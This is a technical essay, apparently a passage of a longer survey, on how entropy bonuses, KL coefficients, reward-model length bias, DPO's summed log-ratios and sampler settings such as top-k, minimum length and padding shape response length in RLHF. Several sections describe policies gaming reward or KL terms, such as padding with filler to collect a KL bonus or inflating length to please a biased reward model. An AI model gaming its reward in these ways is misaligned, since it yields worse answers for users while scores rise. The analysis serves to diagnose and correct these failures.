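AEnt calculates entropy over only the likeliest tokens, after rescaling their probabilities, and adjusts its coefficient during training. In the first setting, it raised the coefficient when this entropy fell below 0.15 and lowered it when the entropy rose above 0.24. With a constant coefficient, entropy and response length both grew uncontrollably, and the extra text repeated earlier reasoning without improving accuracy. The adaptive coefficient limited the growth of both, with similar accuracy.

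The plain bonus barely improved accuracy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the first model scored 45.2% with the plain bonus, 45.0% with GRPO alone, and 46.8% with AEnt. The plain bonus also made responses somewhat longer, though Shen describes the increase as mild.

High entropy and long responses don't always go together. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, compared GRPO alone with two variants, one that adds an entropy term to the loss and one that adds it to each token's advantage. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO alone, responses grew until about step 1,000 and then shortened slightly. With the entropy term in the advantage, responses kept growing and became longer than in either of the other runs. Yet at step 2,000 that run's entropy was 0.17, compared with 0.34 under GRPO alone. The run with the entropy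 term in the loss had higher entropy, which spiked after step 1,500.

Cheng and colleagues shape the advantage by adding α times the token's entropy, treated as a constant, up to half the size of the original advantage. They set α to 0.4 and present the method as a way to promote longer and deeper reasoning. But each token is credited only with its own entropy, not with the entropy of later tokens. Without the limit, the added term would be the same whichever token the policy drew, so it would have no effect on average.

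The method has an average effect only because of the limit, and that effect depends on how hard the prompt is. If the policy solves a prompt one time in eight, correct responses have an advantage of about 2.65 and wrong ones −0.38. At a position with 1 nat of entropy, the bonus adds 0.40 to the advantage of a correct response and 0.19 to that of a wrong one, so the gap between them widens by about 7%. For a prompt solved seven times in eight, the gap narrows by the same amount. The method therefore gives more weight to uncertain decisions on hard problems. Hard problems often need longer solutions, which might explain the growth in length, but the experiments don't test this.

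The extra length doesn't seem to have been padding. Cheng and colleagues found that responses to the test problems were much longer than under GRPO alone but had about the same rate of repetition. In one example, GRPO alone gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens, and the shaped advantage led to a correct one in 3,023. Compared with the ordinary entropy term, the shaped advantage scored higher on the 2025 AIME (11.8% versus 9.3%) but lower on the 2024 AIME (12.6% versus 16.0%).

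### Runs that measured entropy or accuracy instead

The effect of a fixed coefficient can vary greatly between datasets. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe training Mistral's first reasoning models without a KL penalty. In side experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, they added an entropy bonus to the loss, with the same coefficient for two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics, but rose too much when it contained both mathematics and code.

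They reported only entropy for these runs, so the results don't show what happened to length. Shen's runaway case suggests that length could have risen with entropy on the mixed dataset, but Cheng and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer one from the other. The Magistral experiments do show that a coefficient tuned on one dataset may be far too weak or too strong on another. An accumulating entropy reward would have the same problem, because the amount it adds for an extra token depends on the entropy of the text.

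Rastogi and colleagues controlled entropy through PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much training can change a token's probability relative to the model that generated the samples. Raising the upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. In their main training, they kept the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability between 1.26 and 1.28. Because this method adds no per-token reward, it avoids the direct length incentive of an entropy bonus.

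An entropy bonus may do more harm when responses can be longer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that the bonus moves probability to unsuitable tokens, and that a single one can ruin a chain of reasoning. If the chance of such a token is 0.01% at each position, a 512-token response has a 95% chance of containing none, and a 4,096-token response has a 66% chance. Assuming that every such token ruins the response is a worst case, since models can recover from some errors.

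In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different caps on response length, with no KL penalty and with the entropy bonus in the loss. On MATH, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when the cap was 512 tokens, but every coefficient tested reduced it at caps of 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points with a 32-token cap and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, with a 512-token cap.

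These experiments varied the maximum response length but didn't report the actual lengths. The bonus also did little damage at moderate coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.001 and an 8,192-token cap, it lowered MATH accuracy from 57.04% to 56.64% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it from 73.52% to 73.66% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that long reasoning becomes statistically impossible under a global entropy bonus.

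Huang and colleagues sampled test responses only from the most likely tokens that together covered 70% of the probability, which would remove rare stray tokens. The harm therefore more likely came from what the policy learned during training than from stray tokens at test time, unless the bonus had moved a very large share of probability to unsuitable tokens.

TRE applies the entropy bonus only to plausible tokens. One version uses the two most likely tokens and multiplies their entropy by about 17 to match the scale of entropy over the full vocabulary. When one of the two is the stop token, the bonus pushes the choice between stopping and continuing towards even odds, so it could make responses much longer or much shorter.

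The study includes a test with a learned reward model, which is closer to ordinary RLHF than the mathematics problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 1,024-token cap, PPO reached an average reward of 3.24. The plain bonus lowered it to 3.19, and the best version of TRE raised it to 3.88. The study doesn't report response lengths, so longer answers could account for part of that gain if the reward model gave them higher scores.

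Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, make a similar argument about unlikely tokens in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*. At a typical position, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. They measure the pressure on the remaining tokens by summing |1 + log π| over them, and argue that the total grows in proportion to response length.

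This measure probably exaggerates the problem. It describes pressure on probabilities but leaves out how the model's parameters produce them, a limitation noted in the paper. The push on a token's logit is multiplied by the token's probability. For 152,000 tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, the pushes add up to about 0.003, compared with 0.2 on the stop token in the earlier example. GRPO's reward term also contributes at every token, so greater length doesn't by itself increase the entropy bonus's relative weight.

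Their experiment better supports the role of unlikely tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.92% on the 2024 AIME after GRPO. Adding an entropy bonus over the full vocabulary reduced this to 53.23%, while restricting the same bonus to likely tokens gave 58.13%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the 4.69-point drop is about 1.4 problems, and they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

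The claim about length has weaker support. Hu and colleagues varied the response cap only for their own method, Info-GRPO. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 37.08% with a 2,000-token cap to 45.83% with an 8,000-token cap, but ordinary GRPO might also improve with a higher cap. The experiment doesn't measure how the harm from a plain entropy bonus changes with response length.

### Rewarding low entropy

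Some methods reverse the sign and reward the policy for being certain. If this term is part of the reward and is summed over the response, every uncertain token lowers the return. At an entropy of 0.5 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.01, 500 extra tokens reduce the return by 2.5. The term therefore favours short responses while the policy is still uncertain.

The policy can also avoid the entropy penalty by becoming deterministic. If it always writes the same response to a prompt, its entropy is zero whether that response has 50 tokens or 5,000. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives one highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the entropy term doesn't favor short or long responses among those with equal scores. Repetitive text also incurs little penalty, since a model that has started to repeat itself usually assigns a very high probability to the next token. The length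 incentive therefore depends on whether training shortens the high-entropy text before it makes the policy deterministic.

With a KL penalty in the reward as well, and α now the weight of the penalty on entropy, the optimal policy for α below β is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(β/(β−α)) × exp(s(x, y)/(β−α)).

Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus raises the exponent on the reference above 1, so responses that are likely under the reference become even more likely relative to the others. With α at 0.01, β at 0.05 and the same typical-set assumption, 100 extra tokens at 0.5 nats each reduce the total probability of responses of that length by a factor of e^12.5. This is a larger effect than the e^8.3 gain from an entropy bonus of the same size, because reversing the sign also reduces the total weight on the policy's log-probability from 0.06 to 0.04. If α is equal to or above β, the optimum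 is again a policy that gives one response every time, except for ties when α equals β.

If the code averages entropy over a response's tokens, the policy can reduce the penalty by adding predictable text, as it can with an averaged KL penalty. The entropy penalty may then lengthen responses instead.

An entropy penalty in the loss sharpens each next-token distribution but doesn't reward the policy for avoiding later tokens by ending the response sooner. It makes the stop token more likely where it is already the most likely token and less likely where it is rare. A policy that strongly favours stopping at certain points would stop there more reliably, while one that rarely stops could produce longer responses.

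Info-GRPO uses both an entropy penalty and an entropy bonus. For half of the responses, it adds a short instruction with a random number to the prompt and trains the policy to have low entropy. For the other half, it uses the original prompt and rewards high entropy at half the weight. The aim is for different numbers to lead to different lines of reasoning, each of which the policy follows with confidence. On the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Info-GRPO scored 62.08% on the 2024 AIME, but giving the two terms equal weight reduced the score to 52.50%. Hu and colleagues' main results cover accuracy, diversity and entropy, so they don't show whether the low-entropy term shortened responses.

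## Setting the KL coefficient when the reward model prefers long responses

A learned reward model often scores longer responses higher even when they are no better, and this can lengthen responses far more than the KL penalty shortens them. Raising the KL coefficient β limits the growth, but it also limits the improvements the developer wants and doesn't remove the reward model's preference for length.

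### How much longer responses get at a given β

Suppose each extra token adds a to the score, and the rest of the score has the same distribution at every length. Under the Gibbs optimum, the probability of a response of length T is then proportional to

π_ref(T) exp(aT/β),

where π_ref(T) is the reference model's probability of writing T tokens for that prompt. When a/β is small, mean length rises by about

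a × Var(T) / β,

where Var(T) is the variance of the reference's response lengths for a single prompt.

If a = 0.005 and response length has a standard deviation of 30 tokens (a variance of 900), mean length rises by about 112 tokens when β is 0.04 and by about 38 when β is 0.12.

These figures are rough because they assume that the reference's lengths follow a normal distribution, and real lengths usually have a longer right tail. For a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation, the rise at β = 0.12 is 60 tokens. At β = 0.04, exp(aT/β) grows faster than the reference's probabilities fall, so the optimal policy writes up to the length cap. This happens whenever the reference's chance of stopping at each late position stays below 1 − exp(−a/β). This threshold is about 12% at β = 0.04 and 4% at β = 0.12.

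The same approximation applies to features other than length, whose averages shift by roughly their covariance with the score, measured over the reference's responses, divided by β. Tripling β therefore cuts all the shifts to about a third without changing their relative sizes much. Suppose a useful trait, such as giving a worked example, adds 0.1 to the score and appears in 10% of the reference's responses. The optimal policy includes it 58% of the time with β at 0.04, but only 20% of the time with β at 0.12. Limiting the growth in length to 20 tokens would require a β of 0.225, and the trait would then appear 15% of the time.

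During training, a penalty in the reward can discourage long responses more directly. If the policy diverges by 0.02 nats per token, the KL penalty subtracts 0.0008 for each extra token with β at 0.04 and 0.0024 with β at 0.12, while the reward model adds 0.005. Cancelling that bonus would require a β of 0.25.

The effect of a given KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore need different coefficients.

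### Tripling β on Llama-7B

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a larger β, which they write as λ, by fine-tuning Llama-7B with PPO at 0.04 and again at 0.12. They used three datasets: WebGPT (long-form questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences derived from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences). Training did not converge at β values above 0.12.

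| Dataset and model | Mean tokens | Mean reward | Preferred to standard PPO | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, supervised model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% | |
| WebGPT, β = 0.04 (standard) | 230 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.0% |
| WebGPT, β = 0.12 | 120 | −0.06 | 45% | 15.1% |
| Stack, supervised model | 203 | 0.05 | 42% | |
| Stack, β = 0.04 (standard) | 257 | 0.74 | 50% | 53.4% |
| Stack, β = 0.12 | 250 | 0.30 | 45% | 56.5% |
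| RLCD, supervised model | 59 | 4.40 | 37% | |
| RLCD, β = 0.04 (standard) | 94 | 5.50 | 50% | 27.2% |
| RLCD, β = 0.12 | 97 | 5.20 | 43% | 19.1% |

The preference figures come from language models acting as judges, which may themselves favour long answers.

On WebGPT, tripling β cut the growth in length from 130 tokens to 20, a larger reduction than the formula's factor of three. On RLCD, tripling β didn't shorten responses at all, although it lowered both reward and preference. The Stack results are weak evidence of β's effect, because the test capped responses at 256 tokens and both policies' responses were close to that limit. The cap probably also lowered the WebGPT figure of 230.

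For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from longer responses. A larger β raised the non-length share on two datasets and lowered it on the third, so it didn't reliably make the policy improve in other ways. On WebGPT, the gain within bins was only 0.02 at the standard β and 0.03 at the larger one, so the share rose mainly because the policy gained less from length. The 2% figure is also shaky, since the supervised model and the standard PPO policy had few bins in common.

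When the reward model was trained for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO against it didn't lengthen responses. This suggests that the reward model, not PPO itself, was the main cause of the longer responses in the other runs.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

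1 − |T/L − 1|,

which peaks at a target length L. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Below the target, each extra token adds 1/L to the reward, or 0.0064 on WebGPT, which is close to the value of a assumed earlier.

| Dataset | Supervised model | Length reward, with KL | Length reward, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 118 tokens | 167 tokens |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 98 tokens | 163 tokens |
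| Stack | 203 tokens | 252 tokens | 248 tokens |

The KL penalty held length down substantially on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the target and the cap were too close together for length to differ much.

Another of their baselines allows a rough check of the theory. When they sampled eight responses to each WebGPT prompt from the supervised model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens. The largest of eight normal draws is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a single prompt's lengths have a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. With β at 0.04, the Gibbs optimum for the length reward then averages about 150 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 118. PPO may not have had time to reach the optimum, since most runs lasted 150 to 200 steps. Writing more may also have changed the style of the whole response, which would have added KL at many positions.

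Judges preferred the policy trained on a length reward with a KL penalty to the supervised model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. Standard PPO with a learned reward model scored 58%, 63% and 58%. Without the KL penalty, the length reward scored only 53%, 51% and 58%, even though its responses were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive text would have a high KL divergence from the supervised model, so the penalty pushes the policy to add description instead. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences, because the longest-of-eight responses were also longer than the length-trained policy's on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons there.

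### Length growth with newer reward models

Responses still grow longer during training with better models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model, and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but this score doesn't correct for length.

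The 4-billion-parameter version's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, which does not correct for length, but its win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9% on AlpacaEval, which does.

This agrees with the 2023 finding that optimising a learned reward can produce much longer responses. Li and colleagues used only one value of β, so their result doesn't show how β affects length. They also put the KL term in the loss, mapped the scores to between 0 and 1, and normalised them within each group, so their coefficient of 0.001 isn't directly comparable to Singhal and colleagues' 0.04.

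Training with a reward model that prefers long responses doesn't always make responses longer. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) ran PPO on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with a reward model whose scores rose strongly with length. Average length was 2,061 before PPO and 2,048 after it (the table gives no unit). The supervised model already wrote long responses, so longer ones may have earned little extra reward.

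### Correcting the preference for length

A developer can instead try to bring a itself to zero. In the formula, this removes the growth in length at any β, so the developer can choose β for its other effects.

Balancing the preference data is the most direct way to reduce a reward model's preference for long responses. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, people or labelling rules chose the longer response only 56% to 63% of the time. Yet across responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Most training pairs were hard for the models to learn, and the models' confident predictions tended to favour the longer response, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

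Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the supervised model's 203, and judges preferred it to standard PPO 57% of the time. The policy trained with the larger β averaged 250 tokens and was preferred to standard PPO 45% of the time. But balancing hardly reduced the correlation on RLCD, which went from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so removing the length signal can leave very little else to optimise. The table of trained policies has no result for balancing on WebGPT.

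Subtracting a length penalty from the score is simpler. On RLCD, it produced responses of 72 tokens, compared with 97 for the larger β, at the same mean reward. Judges rated the two about equally against standard PPO, at 44% and 43%. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty failed to converge.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind TRE) estimate the penalty from data. They assume each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They score a large set of responses, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract it from the scores. The method needs no new training and can calibrate 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

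Across 33 reward models, this calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 percentage points, against 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. Individual changes ranged from −1.02 to +9.22 points. The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers are better for some prompts, it removes some of the reward they correctly received. Huang and colleagues tested its effect on trained policies by relabelling preference pairs for DPO, so their experiments don't show how PPO would perform with the calibrated scores.

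Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibrated scores under stronger selection by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. When all AlpacaEval responses were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models tended to score shorter responses higher after calibration, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer responses higher after calibration.

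The policy chooses among responses to one prompt, so a in the formula has to be the slope of score against length within a prompt. A slope fitted across prompts also reflects which prompts call for long answers. Sampling several reference responses per prompt gives both the slope and the variance. Even then, the slope combines the reward model's length bias with any real benefit of a fuller answer.

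Kim and colleagues tried to separate length from content by editing the responses. They used GPT-4o-mini to write some versions with the same content at a different length, and others with different content at about the same length. A pair counted as length-biased if more than half of the same-content edits reversed the reward model's choice, which happened for 47% of about 50,000 pairs. They then trained the reward model on the corrected comparisons.

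With the corrected reward model, PPO responses averaged 1,118 instead of 2,048, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97% to 37.18%. But the new reward model may not be neutral about length. The supervised model averaged 2,061, and under the formula with a = 0, length should halve only if shorter responses were also better. The reward model was also still weak. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance.

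### Penalties that depend on the score

A fixed length penalty has the drawback that a policy can earn reward by writing very short, poor responses. Li and colleagues found that every additive penalty they tried shortened responses quickly and reduced the task reward. Their alternative multiplies the score by

1 / (1 + α × T / average length in the group).

A good response then gains more from being short than a poor one with a score near zero, which gains almost nothing. On Qwen3-8B, average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto stayed at 1,178 tokens, compared with 2,343 under ordinary GRPO, and the score rose from 90.6 to 92.8.

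The coefficient α for chat was 0.00133, so a response twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its score relative to an average one. GRPO probably makes such a small penalty effective by dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when most scores in a group are close to 1. The method also needs non-negative scores, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward the policy for writing more.

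### Shifting the bias to another feature

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and the covariance approximation shows how it can happen. Suppose confident responses tend to be shorter because they leave out caveats. A reward for length then also lowers confidence, and removing that reward lets confidence rise.

In an invented example, confidence is scored from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −0.3 with length. With a = 0.005, β = 0.04 and the same 30-token standard deviation in length, the length reward lowers average confidence by about 0.11. Cancelling the length reward removes this effect, so it no longer counteracts any reward the model gives for confidence itself.

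Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each setting. Going from no penalty to the largest one had these effects:

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
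| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty, not RLHF in general, caused the damage.

The mechanism is less clear from the experiment. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation moved from length to confidence, since reward models tend to give hedged responses low scores. But a policy under pressure to be brief might also drop caveats and useful recall to save tokens, even if confidence earned no reward. Comparison runs using a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

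A correlation between two features also doesn't guarantee that penalizing one will increase the other. The GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy under a length penalty, even though sycophantic responses were shorter in a separate study of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts. In that study, responses that endorsed a poster whom other users had judged at fault were 124.5 characters shorter on average.

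The problem can't be predicted from a reward model's test scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with identical results on a fixed test set, can improve one policy and harm another, depending on the reference model. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response, because the covariances in the formula depend on which responses the reference model tends to write.

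They recommend optimising at least two different reference models against the corrected scores, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. A larger β avoids this side effect because it shrinks all the shifts together, including the wanted ones.

### Length in DPO's training signal

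DPO also adds up log-ratios over tokens, because it treats β times a response's total log-ratio as that response's reward. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the margin is

Δ = β × (sum of log-ratios in the preferred response − sum in the rejected response),

and the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. Training raises the margin.

Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened responses, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Bias in the preference data could explain this. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the sum over tokens in DPO's implicit reward is another cause.

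Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses have an average log-ratio of +0.02 per token. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the margin is +0.6. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is −0.6. Since the average log-ratio is the same for both responses, the margin comes entirely from their difference in length.

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that pairs with a longer preferred response contribute more to training is only partly right. A long preferred response does contribute more token terms, all of which raise its probability. But the gradient's weight is βσ(−Δ), which falls as the margin grows, so the first pair in the example gets a weight factor of 0.35 and the second gets 0.65. The sign of this effect depends on the log-ratios. If training has lowered the probability of both responses by 0.02 per token, the two margins swap.

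Summing per-token log-ratios is correct in DPO's theory, because the Gibbs optimum fixes each response's total log-ratio. The length bias arises because the model changes the log-probabilities of many tokens by similar amounts and so can't match that optimum.

### Sampling or averaging the log-ratios

Lu and colleagues propose SamPO, which draws the same number of tokens from each response. If one has 400 tokens and the other 100, it keeps all 100 from the shorter response and a random 100 from the longer one. On average, the margin becomes

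β × (length of the shorter response) × (difference in mean log-ratio).

In the example above, both margins of ±0.6 become zero on average. But SamPO ignores three quarters of the longer response at each step. If a few tokens account for most of that response's quality, each has only a 25% chance of being included in the margin.

To test the effect of length, the SamPO paper split the UltraFeedback preference data by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. Tulu2-13B trained with DPO averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks when it used the longer-preferred pairs, but only 40.6% when it used the shorter-preferred pairs. Training on the shorter-preferred pairs with SamPO instead raised the average to 49.7%. This is good evidence that DPO handles short preferred responses badly, though the two subsets may differ in more than length.

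SimPO goes further and drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability of the tokens in each response. The methods had very different effects on length across datasets:

| Method | Tulu2-13B, tokens | Length-controlled win rate | HH-RLHF, tokens | Wins over supervised model | TL;DR, tokens | Wins over supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 250 | 74.5% | 54 | 61.0% |
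| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 113 | 82.8% | 70 | 65.7% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 15 | 78.9% | 32 | 33.3% |

The Tulu results are on AlpacaEval 2, where the supervised model's responses averaged 262 tokens. The experiments on HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) and TL;DR (summaries) used the much smaller Pythia-2.8B.

SamPO removed only about a third of DPO's growth in length on Tulu, and it led to longer summaries than DPO on TL;DR. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging DPO's log-ratios and multiplying by the pair's mean length. This held Tulu's responses to 283 tokens, but the length-controlled win rate was 14.5%, slightly below DPO's. They prefer sampling because it keeps some of the variation between tokens.

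SimPO's 15-token conversational replies illustrate the main objection to normalising by length, which is that it can make responses too short. For one prompt, the preferred answer offered to provide links, but SimPO wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still judged SimPO better than the supervised model in most comparisons on that dataset, so the problem would not have been visible from the win rate alone. On TL;DR, SimPO's short summaries lost two thirds of the time.

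In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) argue that length normalisation lets a model meet its training objective by cutting low-quality responses short, without learning what was wrong with their content. Averaging gives the stop token a weight of 1/10 in a 10-token response and 1/200 in a 200-token one, so short examples affect when the model stops much more than long ones do. Normalisation therefore replaces one dependence on length with another, as averaging penalties does in policy-gradient training. REFA adds a term that acts directly on the probability of the stop token, so a developer can aim for a particular token budget. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with REFA won 60.29% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, or 52.17% after correcting for length.

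## Stop tokens, padding and sampling settings that distort the KL term

The summed log-ratio averages to a KL divergence, which can't be negative, only if each token comes from the same probabilities that the training code logs. Text-generation libraries can break this condition by dropping unlikely tokens, forbidding the stop token for a while, or filling the end of a response with padding. The average log-ratio can then fall below zero, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus. (Single responses can have negative totals even with correct sampling.)

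### Sampling from a shortened list of tokens

Write μ for the distribution from which the sampler actually draws the next token. The average log-ratio at that position is

KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π).

If the sampler's distribution μ equals the policy π, the second term is zero and the usual penalty remains. The average is negative whenever μ is closer to the reference model than to π.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library lists top-k sampling as one cause of a distorted KL term. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.2 and spreads the other 0.4 over thousands of tokens. With k = 2, the sampler draws only those two words, and each has a log-ratio of log(2/3), or −0.41. With β at 0.05, the policy receives a reward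 of 0.02 per token, or about 8 over 400 such tokens, even though the reference model would choose the same words equally often with the same sampler.

This bonus favours longer responses when the KL term is in the reward. It is also 20 times as large as the penalty of 0.001 per token in the earlier examples.

Top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, has the same fault, but the possible error is smaller. The average log-ratio can't fall below the logarithm of the total probability that the policy gives to the tokens the sampler keeps. That limit is −0.11 nats per token for top-p sampling with p = 0.9, compared with −7.6 for top-k sampling with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 100,000.

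### A forced minimum length

Some generation settings block the stop token until the response reaches a minimum length. Suppose the reference would stop with probability 0.05 and the policy with probability 0.95, and both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The sampler must choose one of those other tokens, which have a total probability of 0.05 under the policy and 0.95 under the reference, so each has a log-ratio of log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. With β at 0.05, the KL term adds 0.147 to the return for each forced token. Fifty such tokens add 7.4, far more than most differences in score between two answers.

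Two published versions of Hugging Face's guidance differ on how the policy exploits this setting. The *Training FAQ* describes the policy as giving the stop token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. In *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user on the company's forum quotes a version in which the stop token gets a very high probability and the other tokens get very low ones.

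The arithmetic supports the version on the forum. If the policy lowered its stop probability from the reference's 0.05 to 0.001, the other tokens would each have a log-ratio of log(0.999/0.95), or about +0.05, and so incur a small penalty. They receive a bonus only if the policy raises its stop probability above the reference's.

The policy can learn to write something that looks finished after a few words, which raises its own stop probability, and then collect the bonus on filler until the minimum length. It can learn this because reward-to-go credits earlier tokens with the bonuses that follow. The bonus doesn't directly train the policy to raise the stop probability, because PPO treats each log-ratio as a fixed number. But before the minimum length, the sampler never draws the stop token, so the KL term never penalizes the policy for giving that token more probability than the reference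 model does.

k1 in the loss is worse in this respect. With correct sampling it has no average effect, but here each update lowers the probability of the tokens drawn and so raises that of the blocked stop token. k2 and k3 in the loss still pull the stop probability back towards the reference's.

A developer who needs a minimum length can remove the bonus by blocking the stop token in both models and rescaling the remaining probabilities before computing the log-ratios. The average log-ratio is then a KL divergence again.

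### Padding after the response

Training code generates responses in batches and pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. The policy doesn't sample the padding tokens, so their log-ratios don't average to a KL divergence. According to the forum version of the guidance, a policy can exploit padding by giving it a very low probability, unless the code masks or removes it.

Padding creates a length incentive that depends on the rest of the batch. A 50-token response in a batch whose longest response has 400 tokens gets 350 padding tokens. If the policy gives each padding token half the probability that the reference does, then with β at 0.05 the padding adds 12.1 to the return. The 400-token response gets no such bonus, so the policy gains by stopping early. If the policy instead gives each padding token twice the reference's probability, the padding subtracts 12.1 and favours long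 responses.

Many models have no separate padding token, and the *Training FAQ* recommends padding with the stop token instead. Code that masks every stop token would then also mask the real one at the end of each response, so the policy would get no training signal on the decision to stop. The mask should start after the first stop token.

### Responses that reach the length cap

A response that reaches the length cap ends without a stop token, so its total KL leaves out that token's log-ratio. The omission usually matters little, because the policy and reference start as the same model. It can matter a lot if the reference is a base model and the policy has learned to end its replies with a chat model's stop token. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, the log-ratio is 13.7. With β at 0.05, the policy incurs a penalty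 of 0.69 for ending a response with the stop token, and avoids that penalty if it reaches the cap instead.

TRL's `missing_eos_penalty` counteracts the incentive to run on by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response without a stop token. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation calls this the "EOS trick" and sets the penalty to 1.0 in its example commands. In the early RLHF papers, a fixed reward of −1 instead replaced the score of an unfinished continuation, so a high score couldn't compensate for failing to finish.

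The right penalty size depends on the reward model. In the documentation's sample output, two finished summaries score 3.9 and 6.8, so a penalty of 1.0 is modest by comparison.

A penalty for reaching the length cap does little to shorten responses that finish before it. If continuing from some position has a 2% chance of reaching the cap, a penalty of 1.0 lowers the value of continuing by 0.02. A reward model that adds 0.005 for each extra token offsets that in four tokens.

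### Settings for PPO training

The settings below come from the *Training FAQ*, except for the last two, which come from the summarisation example in the *PPO Trainer* documentation.

| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `min_length` | −1 | Leaves the stop token available throughout |
| `top_k` | 0.0 | Keeps the whole vocabulary |
| `top_p` | 1.0 | Keeps the whole vocabulary |
| `do_sample` | True | Draws tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest |
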